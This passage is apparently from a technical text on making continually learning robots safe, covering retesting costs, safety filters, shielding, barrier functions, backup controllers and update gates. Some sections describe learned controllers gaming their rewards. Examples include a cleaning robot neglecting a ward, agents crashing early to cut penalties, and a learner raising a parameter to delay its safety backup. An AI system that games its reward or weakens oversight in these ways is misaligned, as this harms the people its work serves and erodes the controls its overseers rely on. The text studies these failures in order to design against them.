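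D ≤ γD + γα, and therefore D ≤ γα/(1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and α is the largest change in action probabilities in any state. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.001, D can reach 0.099. A policy that changes one action in 1,000 can therefore move almost a tenth of its discounted visits to other states. The old tests may have examined some of those states thoroughly and others hardly at all, and D does not distinguish between them.

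### What trust-region methods guarantee

Some learning algorithms already limit how much the policy changes in each training step. The permitted range is the *trust region*, and Schulman and colleagues' algorithm, TRPO, is a well-known example. Their theorem for infinitely long tasks is a close relative of the failure bound:

return of new policy ≥ L − 4εγα²/(1 − γ)²

L is the return that the new policy would get if it visited the same states as the old one. The term after it is an allowance for the new policy visiting different states. ε is the most by which any action can be better or worse than the old policy's average choice in the same state. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the allowance is about 0.04 for α = 0.001 and about 4 for α = 0.01.

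The allowance grows with the square of the change, so it is almost zero for small steps, whereas the failure bound grows roughly in proportion to d. The difference comes from L. A trust-region method uses data to estimate how good the changed actions are, and the theorem limits only the remaining error. After 3,000 clean runs, a safety engineer has no failures from which to make the corresponding estimate, and the old policy may never have tried the actions that matter.

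If the reward is faulty, the theorem also guarantees the wrong quantity. It sets a minimum for the return, and reward hacking raises the return. The same mathematics can apply to a safety cost, and *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) sets out a version used by CPO, one of the algorithms that Coursey and colleagues compared. But somebody has to define that cost, and one that measures only collisions would not prevent the robot from neglecting the ward.

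In practice, trust-region methods also relax the theory. Schulman and colleagues found that the penalty given by their theorem would make the training steps very small. TRPO therefore limits a different measure of change, the average *KL divergence* over the states that the old policy visits. Even a KL limit of 0.01 in every state would allow a total variation of about 0.07. Guaranteeing a total variation of at most 0.0000017 would require a KL limit of about six trillionths.

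Averaging also causes a safety problem because rare situations barely affect the average. Suppose a child runs in front of the robot in one of every 10,000 states it visits, and an update reduces the robot's probability of braking in that state from 99% to 1%. This adds only 0.00045 to the average KL divergence. *PACT* (2026), a method for making robot arms safer, similarly limits total variation averaged over the states that the old policy reached. Such limits can make training steadier, but meeting them is poor evidence that a robot will still brake for a child.

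### The cost of testing again

A maker could instead test each new policy from the beginning. For the cleaner, 3,000 ten-minute runs take 500 hours, so a maker that updates the policy every day would need 21 robots running tests around the clock. This is expensive but possible, though it becomes impossible when testing for much rarer failures.

In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety, and how long this would take 100 cars running 24 hours a day at an average of 25 miles per hour. They compared the cars with human drivers in the United States, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The distances below are in millions of miles, with the driving time in brackets.

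| What the cars have to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures in testing and 95% confidence | 275 (12.5 years) | 3.9 (2 months) | 1.6 (1 month) |
| Rate known to within 20%, with 95% confidence | 8,800 (400 years) | 125 (5.7 years) | 51 (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% better than the human rate, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement | 11,000 (500 years) | 161 (7.3 years) | 65 (3 years) |

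The first row uses the same calculation as for the 3,000 clean runs. It gives the smallest distances because it assumes that the cars never fail during the test.

These figures are for a single version of the car. A company that released a new driving policy every month and repeated the 275-million-mile test each time would need about 15,000 cars driving nonstop. If one of them killed somebody, the test would need even more miles. Wang and colleagues' robots loaded the latest policy before each new attempt, so they could replace a policy long before it had completed 3,000 runs.

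*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's figures in the billions of miles because they use a bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This is less of a concern for the 8.8-billion-mile figure, which corresponds to 96 deaths, because RAND's Kalra and Paddock recommend the approximation only when they expect more than 30 failures. The 275-million-mile figure does not use the approximation.

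Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers also need other methods, including simulation and tests of specific scenarios. A simulator can test a new policy overnight, but the results apply only to the policy it tested, and an update may take the robot into situations that the simulator represents badly. If the simulated lobby has an ordinary wall in place of the real glass one, running more simulations will not reveal the problem.

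Zhao and colleagues suggest that if a separate safety system catches most dangerous failures, the failure rate of the whole vehicle might stay roughly constant while the learned part changes, which would make some retesting unnecessary. They call this only a first approximation, because further learning changes the kinds of failure that the safety system has to catch. For example, a brake that reliably catches the old policy's mistakes may react too late when the new policy makes different ones.

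### Counting old evidence without trusting it completely

Discarding earlier test results after every update also wastes information. If a new policy is very probably no worse than one with a long clean record, that record should count as evidence for the new one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines how much weight it should get. The paper notes that some regulation already relies on this kind of comparison. French railway law, for example, requires a changed system to be at least as safe as it was before.

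Their simplest case assumes that the old system's failure probability pₐ is known exactly. An assessor has confidence c that the new system is no worse. In the worst case consistent with that belief, the new system's expected failure probability is

1 − (1 − pₐ)c

With pₐ = 0.001 and c = 0.99, this is about 0.011. A 1% doubt about the update raises the worst-case figure to about eleven times pₐ, because the formula gives a worse system a failure probability of 1. At 90% confidence the figure is about 0.10. The old record alone does not lower these figures, but testing the new system can.

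Zhao and colleagues apply the same general method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, to self-driving cars. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a probability for every possible failure rate and adjusts these as evidence comes in, but few assessors can justify so many starting probabilities. The conservative version needs only one or two beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the car meets its design goal. It then uses the starting probabilities consistent with those beliefs that lead to the most pessimistic conclusion.

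In their example, the goal is a car 100 times safer than a human driver. If an assessor is already 90% confident that Version A meets the goal, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. With only 10% confidence at the start, it takes 476 million miles. The company then replaces Version A with Version B, and the distance that Version B must drive depends on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse:

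- With complete certainty, Version B needs no further miles.
- With 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million miles without a death.
- With 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million.

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles that Version A needed because the 90% starting confidence was about Version A's design. Version B benefits from that confidence only as far as the assessor believes the two versions are comparable. More evidence about Version A can even make it harder to show that Version B is safe. After an extremely long clean record, the pessimistic calculation gives more weight to the possibility that Version A was exceptionally safe and Version B is not.

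Assessors can easily overestimate the new system's reliability. Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old system's probabilities as the starting point for the new one is unsafe, even when the new one is certainly better. Suppose the old system is equally likely to never fail or to fail in one run in ten, and the new one is equally likely to never fail or to fail in one run in 1,000. After 100 clean runs of the new system, starting from the old system's probabilities gives an expected failure rate of about 0.000003. Starting from the new system's own probabilities gives about 0.0005, which is more than 100 times higher. The estimates differ because 100 clean runs almost rule out a failure rate of one in ten but are weak evidence against one in 1,000.

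For a robot that learns from a reward, the hardest number to justify is the confidence that the update is no worse. If the reward may be faulty, that confidence has to come from measurements of collisions, dirty floors and the other things people care about, rather than from a higher reward. Zhao and colleagues' calculation also assumes that each version has a constant failure rate and that one mile does not affect the next. If the robot is still learning during the test of Version B, the test covers more than one version.

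Evidence from many earlier policies may also help. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) trains a program to judge from stress tests whether a policy is safe, and checks its judgements against 500 other policies with known results. In simulated papermaking and a simulated chemical plant, 4.4% of the policies it approved were unsafe. The formal guarantee is weaker, allowing up to a 10% chance that the program approves an unsafe policy. A policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of scenarios.

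The guarantee also requires the new policy to be *exchangeable* with the 500 others, meaning that the order in which they arrived doesn't matter. Jang and colleagues write that biased selection of policies and training under changing conditions, among other things, break this assumption. A robot that learns in service is likely to have both problems, because the learner favours policies with high rewards and each policy develops from the one before.

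### Which tests to repeat

Software engineers often avoid repeating every test by working out which results a change could affect. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) applies this idea to code review. Its method guarantees that reusing old results gives the same answer as rerunning every test, provided the record of dependencies is accurate. The tests themselves may still miss something important. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) extends the approach to safety cases, with an algorithm that finds which parts of the argument the old evidence still supports after a change.

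This could save the maker of the cleaning robot a good deal of work. A new policy does not alter the strength of the bumper or the wiring of the emergency stop, so the maker can keep the test results for both. The driving test results are much harder to keep, because learning in one place can change how the robot behaves in another. The maker would have to repeat nearly every test of the robot's behaviour, and even a full set of old scenarios might not include the lobby the robot has only just started to visit.

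People who certify software already make such judgements less formally. In interviews for *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), participants said they reused as much evidence as they could after minor changes, and the amount depended partly on negotiation and trust between the vendor and the evaluator. With a learned policy, even agreeing on what counts as a minor change is difficult, because an update that changes every weight slightly may have no visible effect, while one that changes only a few weights may prevent the robot from braking.

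It helps to decide in advance which changes will invalidate a test result. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) recommends that any reliability claim specify the version, the conditions of use and the changes that would require a new assessment. For a robot that keeps a memory of earlier attempts, those changes should include changes to its memory.

A mathematical proof can cover policies that the robot has not learned yet. If engineers prove that every policy in a certain set keeps the robot below walking pace within two metres of a person, the proof still applies as the robot learns new policies within that set. The proof holds only if the model of the robot's sensors and movement is accurate and learning can never take the policy outside the set. It also covers only the property that the engineers chose, so a robot could meet the speed limit without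 doing its job, for example by staying parked in a corridor all day.

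## Safety filters that limit each action

Engineers can put a *safety filter* between a robot's policy and its motors. The filter checks each action the policy outputs and replaces it if it could lead to a forbidden state. The filter stays the same even if the policy changes every night, so it can also check actions from policies the robot has not learned yet.

Let S be a set of acceptable states in which the robot always has at least one action that keeps it in S. If the robot starts in S and the filter allows only such actions, every step begins and ends in S, so the robot never leaves it. This is true for any policy, so unlike a guarantee based on old test results, it does not weaken as learning changes the policy.

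A safety filter can protect a system that keeps learning only if every action passes through the filter, learning cannot alter it, and its limits do not depend on one particular policy. Some safety devices fail the last condition. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft, with a table of correct answers for the inputs the network gets wrong. In the paper's best designs, the network is right for at least 97% of the data and the table supplies the rest. The table covers one network's mistakes, so a retrained network would need a new table.

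### Stopping in time

A braking rule is about the simplest useful filter. A vehicle moving at speed v, which takes time t to react and then brakes at a rate a, needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a)

A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 5 m/s², covers 5 metres before the brakes act and 10 metres afterwards, so it needs 15 metres to stop. The filter does not change the policy's actions while the nearest obstacle is farther away than this, and brakes when the gap falls to 15 metres. At lower speeds, the filter brakes at a smaller gap.

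The vehicle will not hit a stationary obstacle, whatever the policy proposes, as long as the sensors detect the obstacle in time, the vehicle reacts within half a second and the brakes slow it by at least 5 m/s².

On a slippery surface that limits deceleration to 2.5 m/s², the vehicle needs 5 + 20 = 25 metres to stop. A filter set for 15 metres still commands braking only when the obstacle is 15 metres away. The vehicle travels 5 metres before it starts to brake, and after the other 10 metres the square of its speed is 100 − 2 × 2.5 × 10 = 50. It hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s, with half its original kinetic energy. The filter worked as specified, but its designers had assumed more grip than the road provided.

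The same proportion applies at other speeds. If a cleaning robot moving at 1 m/s has half the grip that its filter assumes, it will hit an obstacle at about 0.7 m/s. Cleaning robots often reduce their own grip by wetting the floor.

Assuming the worst surface everywhere would avoid this, but it would slow the vehicle down. With 15 metres clear ahead, a filter set for the slippery surface would limit the vehicle to 7.5 m/s even on a dry road. Measuring the grip allows higher speeds, but the filter then depends on another sensor being accurate.

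### Shielding

Some machines can become unsafe in more complicated ways than failing to stop. In *shielding*, engineers use a model of the machine to work out in advance the states from which it can remain safe, then block every action that would take it out of those states.

Suppose a robot moves along a row of squares towards a wall, which it must not hit. Its speed can be 0 to 3 squares per step. At each step it can raise or lower its speed by 1 or keep it the same, and it then moves at the new speed.

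1. Remove every state in which all actions hit the wall. With one free square ahead and a speed of 3, for example, the robot can slow only to 2, which is too fast.
2. Remove every state in which each action either hits the wall or leads to a state already removed. With two free squares and a speed of 3, slowing to 2 takes the robot right up to the wall without touching it. It is then moving too fast to stop on the next step.
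3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove. In this example, the third pass removes nothing.
4. In each remaining state, allow only the actions that lead to another remaining state.

At a speed of 3, the robot needs at least three free squares. A check of only the next step would have accepted two.

*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) applies this method to a simulated aircraft cruising at 2,500 m/s. The model divides altitude, speed, flight-path angle and mass into about 10,000 states, with 20 combinations of throttle and angle of attack. The hard limits cover aerodynamic pressure, load, heating and Mach number. After the calculation, each remaining state has between 1 and 20 allowed actions, and the learner selects from these both when it explores and when it chooses its best action.

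If the model is exact, no policy can break the hard limits. But each of the 10,000 states represents a range of real conditions, and the calculation checks only one point in each range. An action that is safe at that point could be unsafe near the edge of the range. The training procedure still includes a reset for flights that break a hard limit.

The evidence so far is limited. Rastgoftar plots one simulated flight, which starts on a flight path outside the preferred range and recovers without breaking a hard limit. The paper does not compare the method with others or count violations over many flights, and it leaves model uncertainty to future work.

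A shield is also harder to build when its model has many states. Dividing each of four quantities into ten levels gives 10,000 states, but doing the same for the position and speed of each joint in a seven-jointed arm gives 10¹⁴. A shield can protect only against hazards in its model, so the shield for a robot that has to avoid people needs a model of how they move.

### Control barrier functions

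A *control barrier function* replaces the long list of states with a formula. It gives each state a number h(s), which is zero or more in the safe set and negative outside it. For the vehicle, h could be the distance to the obstacle minus the distance it needs to stop. The filter allows an action only if the next state satisfies

h(sₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − λ)h(sₖ)

where λ is greater than 0 and at most 1. In continuous time the rule is dh/dt ≥ −kh, for some positive number k. In both versions the machine can use up its safety margin only gradually. After n steps, h is at least (1 − λ)ⁿ times its starting value, so it cannot become negative if it did not start negative.

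With λ = 0.5, the margin can shrink by at most half in one step. Suppose the vehicle checks its actions every 0.1 seconds, is travelling at 10 m/s and has a margin of 2 metres. Keeping its speed for one step would reduce the margin to 1 metre, which the rule allows. Keeping it for another step would reduce the margin to zero, which the rule forbids, so the filter has to slow the vehicle. Many such filters choose the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed.

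The guarantee requires an accurate prediction of the next state and, wherever h is zero or more, an available action that satisfies the inequality. Distance to the obstacle would not work as h, because a vehicle 1 metre from a wall and driving towards it at 10 m/s still has a positive distance but cannot avoid the crash.

One way to find a suitable h is to start with an evasive manoeuvre. In *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars*, Squires, Odom and Kira (2025) define h for their lane-keeping limits as the smallest safety margin the car would have at any point if it started the manoeuvre now. In this manoeuvre, the car brakes at a fixed rate and steers parallel to the road. They also derive a barrier for a small aircraft, which can level its wings, hold its speed and bring its nose up.

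The method was tested in simulation, with five runs of each algorithm. The aircraft had to follow waypoints, some deliberately placed where it could not reach them without breaking its limits on speed, pitch and altitude. All five comparison algorithms, four of which took safety costs into account, had at least 10,000 unsafe episodes during training. The filtered learner had none, and its reward was close to that of the unconstrained learner.

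On a simulated two-lane road, the filtered car also had no violations, while some algorithms trained to avoid safety penalties learned to crash. Each step in an unsafe state added a 1-point penalty, but a crash ended the episode, so crashing early led to a lower total penalty than driving on and breaking the limits many times. The filter did not depend on the learner getting this trade-off right.

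The zero for the car holds only under the assumption that other drivers stay in their lanes, do not turn or reverse, and brake at no more than 2.87 m/s². Real cars can brake much harder. When both cars are travelling at 70 miles per hour, the filter allows a gap of about 57 metres plus a fixed minimum distance. If the car in front braked at 8 m/s², it would stop in about 61 metres, while the car behind would need 171 metres at the filter's braking rate. The gap would have to be about 110 metres to prevent a collision, unless the car behind could brake harder or change lanes.

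The time between checks also matters. Squires and colleagues cite an earlier aircraft simulation in which a continuous-time rule had to run 200 times a second to avoid collisions. Their rule is designed for discrete steps, so its proof does not rely on the steps being very short.

### A verified backup controller

*Run-time assurance* lets an untrusted controller, such as a neural network, operate the machine under a monitor. The monitor switches control to a simpler, verified backup controller before the machine leaves the region where the backup can keep it safe. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, is a standard design. Engineers have to verify the backup controller and the switch, but not the neural network.

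Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, use it to balance a pole on a moving cart. The state s lists how far the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rotation, are from their target values. The backup controller applies the force Fs, where F is a fixed table of numbers. The monitor calculates

Δ(s) = 1 − sᵀPs

where P is another fixed table. Δ is 1 at the target and 0 at the edge of an oval region of states that lies within the safety limits. If the cart under backup control follows the model ds/dt = As, then sᵀPs changes at the rate sᵀ(AᵀP + PA)s. Engineers choose F and P so that this rate is never positive. Under the backup controller, sᵀPs cannot grow, so a cart that starts inside the region stays inside it.

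The proof assumes that the model is accurate enough, the sensors measure the whole state, and the switch happens in time. The model is linear and simplified, and the monitor checks the state only at intervals, so switching before Δ reaches zero is sensible.

A sudden switch to the backup controller also disrupts learning. Cao and colleagues therefore designed AutoSafe, which brings in the backup controller gradually. If λ is the backup's share of control, then

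executed action = (1 − λ) × proposed action + λ × backup action

λ = (exp(p(1 − Δ)) − 1)/(exp(p) − 1)

Here Δ falls from 1 in clearly safe states to 0 at the boundary, and p controls how late the backup intervenes. With p = 5, the backup's share is about 8% at Δ = 0.5, 22% at Δ = 0.3 and 60% at Δ = 0.1, and it takes over completely at the boundary. As the learner's share shrinks, so does the randomness it adds for exploration.

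The researchers compared AutoSafe with seven other methods on four simulated tasks, running each five times. Results from three of the tasks and three of the other methods show the pattern. Each cell gives the average number of safety violations, followed by the average return.

| Method | Pole on a cart | Drone | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 74.4; 479 | 2,437; 0.6 | 1,896; 602 |
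| Sudden switch to backup | 0; 385 | 50; 17.5 | 0.2; 1,881 |
| Control barrier function | 43.8; 448 | 877; 132 | 17,502; 12.9 |
| AutoSafe | 0; 478 | 0; 741 | 0; 2,015 |

The barrier function's poor results probably reflect this version more than the method in general. It measured the distance to each limit directly, which ignores momentum when the limit is on position. The researchers found that its calculation often had no solution near the safety boundary, and say more tuning might help. The barrier function was also slow, averaging 8.9 milliseconds per step on the four-legged robot, whose control loop allows only 5.

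AutoSafe avoided all violations on the drone and four-legged robot tasks only with a safety margin, in runs where the backup controller took over completely at Δ = 0.5. With no margin, it averaged one violation on each task. On the four-legged robot, the margin lowered the average return from 3,485 to 2,015, although returns varied a lot between runs. When the backup controller was always in control, the drone had no violations but scored only 9.9 because it barely performed its task.

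AutoSafe also lets the learner adjust p to increase its reward. The mandatory takeover at the boundary stays fixed, but the earlier precautions can change. When the backup controller's target conflicted with the task, the learner raised p, which delayed intervention. A faulty reward could therefore lead the learner to weaken those precautions. To keep the whole filter fixed, a maker would need to fix p as well.

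The researchers also ran AutoSafe on a real cart with a pole. A small computer controlled the cart 50 times a second while a workstation sent it updated policies. They report that over three runs the system stayed safe, improved at the task and came to rely less on the backup. This is one of the few tests of a filter on a physical machine that was still learning, but a cart on a short track can fail in far fewer ways than a robot on a ward.

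### Giving the learner only safe directions

ATACOM, a method for robot arms and mobile robots, changes the set of actions the learner can choose from instead of correcting unsafe choices. In Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), its developers compare it to moving over a sphere, where any velocity along the surface keeps you on the surface. ATACOM turns the robot's safety limits into such a surface by adding a variable for the room left before each limit, which converts the limit from an inequality into an equation. The learner then chooses only among directions along the surface.

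This works exactly in continuous time, but robots act in discrete steps. On a circle of radius 1 metre, a 10-centimetre step along the tangent ends 5 millimetres outside the circle, while ten 1-centimetre steps end only 0.5 millimetres outside. More frequent control therefore reduces the error, and ATACOM adds a correction that pulls the robot back.

The 2021 results come from simulated air hockey, with a flat robot arm and a model of a Kuka industrial arm. Both learned the game with few violations, though according to Robohub the number cannot be zero with discrete steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024) develops the theory for robots that adapt while working in the real world. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) again uses simulation, with two air hockey arms and a drone that has to avoid obstacles.

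The original method relies on known equations for the robot's movement and limits. For complicated shapes, *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) uses learned estimates of the distance to an obstacle. This lets the method handle collisions that are hard to describe with a formula, but the filter then contains a learned part that also needs testing.

ATACOM's developers also warn that safety at each step does not ensure safety over a whole journey. Their example is an animal that avoids each predator in turn until the group has it trapped. A cleaning robot could similarly dodge one trolley after another and end up trapped in a corner. Shielding would prevent this if its model included all the trolleys and how they might move.

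### What the learner makes of the filter

A filter changes what the robot experiences, and therefore what it learns. Suppose a robot earns 5 points for approaching a doorway quickly and 4 for approaching it slowly, and someone steps out on one approach in ten. Without a filter, a robot moving fast hits that person and scores −50, so the fast approach averages 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 50 = −0.5 points. After hurting people, the robot would eventually learn to approach slowly.

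With a filter that brakes in time, the robot scores 2 on those approaches instead. The fast approach now averages 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7, which is better than going slowly. Because the filter prevents every collision, the robot learns to rush at doorways and rely on the filter.

What the learner learns also depends on whether it credits the result to the action it proposed or to the one the filter substituted. When someone steps out, the policy proposes to keep going and the filter brakes. If the learner credits the proposed action, it records 2 points for driving towards a person. Every other proposal that the filter replaces with braking gets the same 2 points, so the learner cannot distinguish a slightly unsafe proposal from a terrible one. Cao and colleagues point out that this ambiguity can bias the value estimates. Running a policy trained this way without the filter would also be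 dangerous.

If the learner assigns the reward to the executed action, it correctly records that braking earned 2 points but learns nothing about the action it proposed. When a filter replaces the proposed action, the executed action no longer depends on the policy, so the learner gets little information about how to change the policy so that the filter intervenes less. With AutoSafe's gradual mixing, the executed action still depends on the policy until the backup takes over completely.

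Rastgoftar avoids part of the problem by restricting the learner to permitted actions, including when it estimates the value of the next state. Otherwise, the learner could overvalue a state because of an action that the shield will always block.

A maker could also deduct points for each intervention. In the doorway example, a deduction of more than 7 points makes the slow approach score higher. But the robot can also avoid the deduction by not going through the doorway, just as the cleaner gave up on a ward to avoid a penalty for bumps. The deduction is part of the reward function, so it needs the same scrutiny as the other terms.

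Learners sometimes learn to avoid interventions even without a specific penalty for them. For the simulated aircraft, Squires and colleagues compared a filter that chose an action close to the proposed one with a cruder filter that always carried out the full evasive manoeuvre. The learner earned almost the same reward with the cruder filter, which intervened least often. The researchers suggest that the learner adapted its policy to avoid the drastic correction. On the road, the filter that stayed close to the proposed action performed better.

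In other cases the learner and filter stay in conflict. Cao and colleagues gave the cart a target 10 or 20 centimetres from where the backup controller returned it. When the filter switched suddenly from the learner to the backup, interventions became less frequent at first, then levelled off after about 20,000 steps while errors in the value estimates grew sharply. When the filter mixed the two controllers' actions gradually, the backup's share of control kept falling.

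### Why the number of interventions matters

Real filters sometimes fail, for example when a sensor misses a person or a brake responds late. If a filter fails once in 10,000 interventions and the robot needs one intervention a day, the filter will fail about 0.04 times a year on average. If learning raises the need to 50 interventions a day, the average rises to about 1.8 failures a year, and the chance of at least one failure in a year rises from under 4% to about 84%. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any filter with a fixed chance of failing at each intervention.

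Here the filter is as reliable as it was during validation, but the robot needs it 50 times as often. A maker who tests the filter thoroughly but doesn't track how often it intervenes could miss the whole increase in risk. The failure rate per intervention might also rise, because a changed policy makes different mistakes.

A safety case that relies on a filter should therefore state the intervention rate it assumes. If interventions fall from 50 a day to 5, the robot may have learned to slow down, or it may have stopped using the busy corridor. Counting interventions per doorway passed, as well as per day, would help staff tell which had happened.

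The filter should also record the proposed and executed actions. A rise in proposed speeds could reveal a problem while every movement on the ward still looks safe.

### Forbidden actions and omitted duties

A motion filter corrects unsafe movements, so it does not intervene when a robot stops cleaning a ward. The barrier function h could stay well above zero all day while the robot is in the corridor. Stronger brakes or a more accurate shield would not make the robot resume cleaning.

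Motion filters prevent forbidden actions, but a robot with a duty to clean the ward can also fail by not acting. That duty needs a separate requirement, such as a maximum of 24 hours between visits, which a monitor can check while the robot is in service.

The shielding calculation can handle some duties if engineers add a clock to the state. Suppose the robot must finish cleaning the ward within 24 hours of the end of the last cleaning, and may need 2 hours to charge, 15 minutes to reach the ward and 45 minutes to clean it. It must start preparing no later than 21 hours after the last cleaning ended. From that point, the shield would block other jobs until the robot had finished the ward. This guarantee holds only if the travel and cleaning times are correct and the ward is open.

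The requirement also has to describe the duty accurately. If it only sets a number of visits, a robot could satisfy it by driving into the room and straight out again. A minimum cleaned area would be better, and an independent check for dirt would be better still, because a robot can cover a floor without getting it clean.

A filter can cause neglect as well as fail to detect it. If it requires a metre of clearance on each side and the beds leave less, the robot cannot enter the ward, however well it has learned. Relaxing the limit to get the floor cleaned might put patients at risk, so the limit should normally take priority over the schedule. Someone has to move the beds or clean the ward by hand, so the robot should alert the staff before the 24 hours run out.

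## Testing each update and monitoring the robot in service

A motion filter does not react when a robot stops cleaning a ward. The maker therefore has to check each new policy for neglected duties as well as dangerous movements, before installing it and while it is in use. An *update gate* is a test that a changed policy must pass before it may control the machine.

Suppose the maker of the hospital cleaner trains a new policy every night on the day's experience. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out a typical route from there to full use:

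1. Try the policy on recorded situations that the training did not use.
2. Stress-test it in a simulator.
3. Replay operations in a *digital twin*, a simulation that engineers match closely to one site or machine.
4. Run it in *shadow mode*, where it records what it would have done while the old policy still drives.
5. Install it on a few robots, with extra safeguards.
6. Install it everywhere, but only after testing the monitoring and the *rollback*, the procedure for returning to the old policy.

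This route does not suit online learning because the candidate must stay the same throughout. A maker can still use the route by letting a copy of the policy learn in the background while a frozen policy drives, much like the slow loop in Nguyen and colleagues' humanoid.

### Safety limits in training

Training can rule out some unsafe candidates before they reach the gate. In the method of Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, engineers define one or more costs alongside the reward, such as 1 point for each step the robot spends within half a metre of a patient. They also set a limit d on the expected discounted total of each cost. At each update, the algorithm, CPO, looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward that meets two conditions:

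estimated cost of new policy ≤ d

average KL divergence from old policy ≤ δ

CPO estimates the new policy's cost from the old policy's experience so, like TRPO, it keeps the two policies similar. Achiam and colleagues prove that, at worst,

true cost of new policy ≤ d + √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the most by which the new policy's choice in any one state changes the expected future cost. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the last term is about 1,400. But if the robot can incur at most 1 point per step, its discounted total can never exceed 100, so this bound rules out nothing. Reducing the term to 1 would require δ to be about five billionths.

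CPO takes steps too large for its theory to give a useful guarantee, but it can do much better than its worst case, as it did with Coursey and colleagues' simulated runner. *Embedding Safety into RL* proposes a successor that reshapes the trust region to contain only safe policies, but "safe" still means that the chosen costs stay within their limits.

Constraints can also help keep a robot doing its duties. If the maker counts every hour that a ward goes uncleaned beyond 24 hours and caps the total, a policy that abandons the ward breaks the constraint even if the reward favours it. This only helps if somebody has thought of the duty and can measure it.

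### SafeAdapt's region of safe weights

A safety limit that applies only on average still allows individual violations. In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) instead calculate in advance how much the network's weights can change without making the policy unsafe on its original task.

Engineers first label every action in every state, marking it unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly to a forbidden state. The algorithm then draws a box around the tested weights, which limits how far each weight can rise or fall. It calculates how the network's outputs could vary within the box, and makes the box as large as it can while keeping the network's chosen action safe in every labelled state. The robot can then learn by any gradient-based method. If a training step moves a weight outside the box, the algorithm moves it back to the edge.

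In a state with M safe actions, the method requires the probabilities of those actions to add up to more than M/(M + 1). With three safe actions, the threshold is 75%. At least one of them must then have a probability above 25%, while the unsafe actions together have less than 25%, so the most likely action is safe.

The researchers tested SafeAdapt in Frozen Lake, a small grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. The agent learned one map, then adapted to another with the holes in different places. The results are averages over ten training runs.

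| Method | Old map: dangerous states handled safely | Old map: safe journeys | Old map: reward | New map: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Unrestricted learning | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

In a second game, the agent had to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones. SafeAdapt again kept every labelled state safe and performed as well as unrestricted learning on the new layout, but its reward on the old layout fell from 1.96 to 0.91. An agent can therefore obey all its old safety rules while becoming much worse at its old task.

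The guarantee depends on the set of labelled examples, called the demonstration data. A program can list every dangerous state on a small grid, but it can't list every camera image a hospital robot might see. The proof does not cover situations missing from the list. For example, a proof for the old map does not cover the holes in the new one. The proof also assumes that the robot always takes its preferred action, so it doesn't cover a robot that explores by acting at random.

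SafeAdapt addresses learning after release, and a faulty reward cannot weaken its guarantee because the labels are separate from the reward. However, the labels would still allow a robot to turn round at the door of a ward, because doing so leads to no forbidden state.

### Estimating a policy from old logs

The cheapest test of a finished candidate uses records that the maker already has. In *high-confidence policy improvement*, which Thomas and colleagues developed in 2015, the maker accepts a candidate only if it is very probably better than a baseline, usually the current policy. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) uses a version that accepts the candidate if

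average gain − z × s/√n > 0

where the gain is the estimated improvement over the baseline, s is its standard deviation, n is the number of test runs and z sets the confidence level (1.645 for 95%).

Suppose the new policy cleans 2 square metres more per run on average, with a standard deviation of 20. After 100 runs, the left-hand side is 2 − 1.645 × 2 = −1.29, so the robot keeps its old policy. After 400 runs, it is 2 − 1.645 × 1 = 0.355, so the new policy passes.

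A maker that tests ten candidates is more likely to pass a bad one by luck than a maker that tests only one. *Policy Learning with Abstention* divides the permitted error among the candidates. Here, that would raise z to about 2.58, so 400 runs would no longer be enough. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) uses a looser standard that limits the expected share of bad policies among those that pass.

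The calculation requires results for the new policy, but the logs were recorded under the old one. The usual correction, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to logged runs that the new policy is more likely to produce than the old one was. For each step of a run, it divides the new policy's probability of taking the logged action by the old policy's. The run's weight is the product of these ratios.

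These weights quickly become very large. Suppose the old policy took its preferred action 90% of the time and the update raises this to 99%. Each step where the robot took that action then has a ratio of 0.99/0.9 = 1.1, and a run of 100 such steps has a weight of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. The new policy would produce a run like this 37% of the time, but the old policy produced one about once in 38,000 runs. A log of 3,000 runs from the old policy has about an 8% chance of containing one. If it does, that run will probably count several times as much as all the others together.

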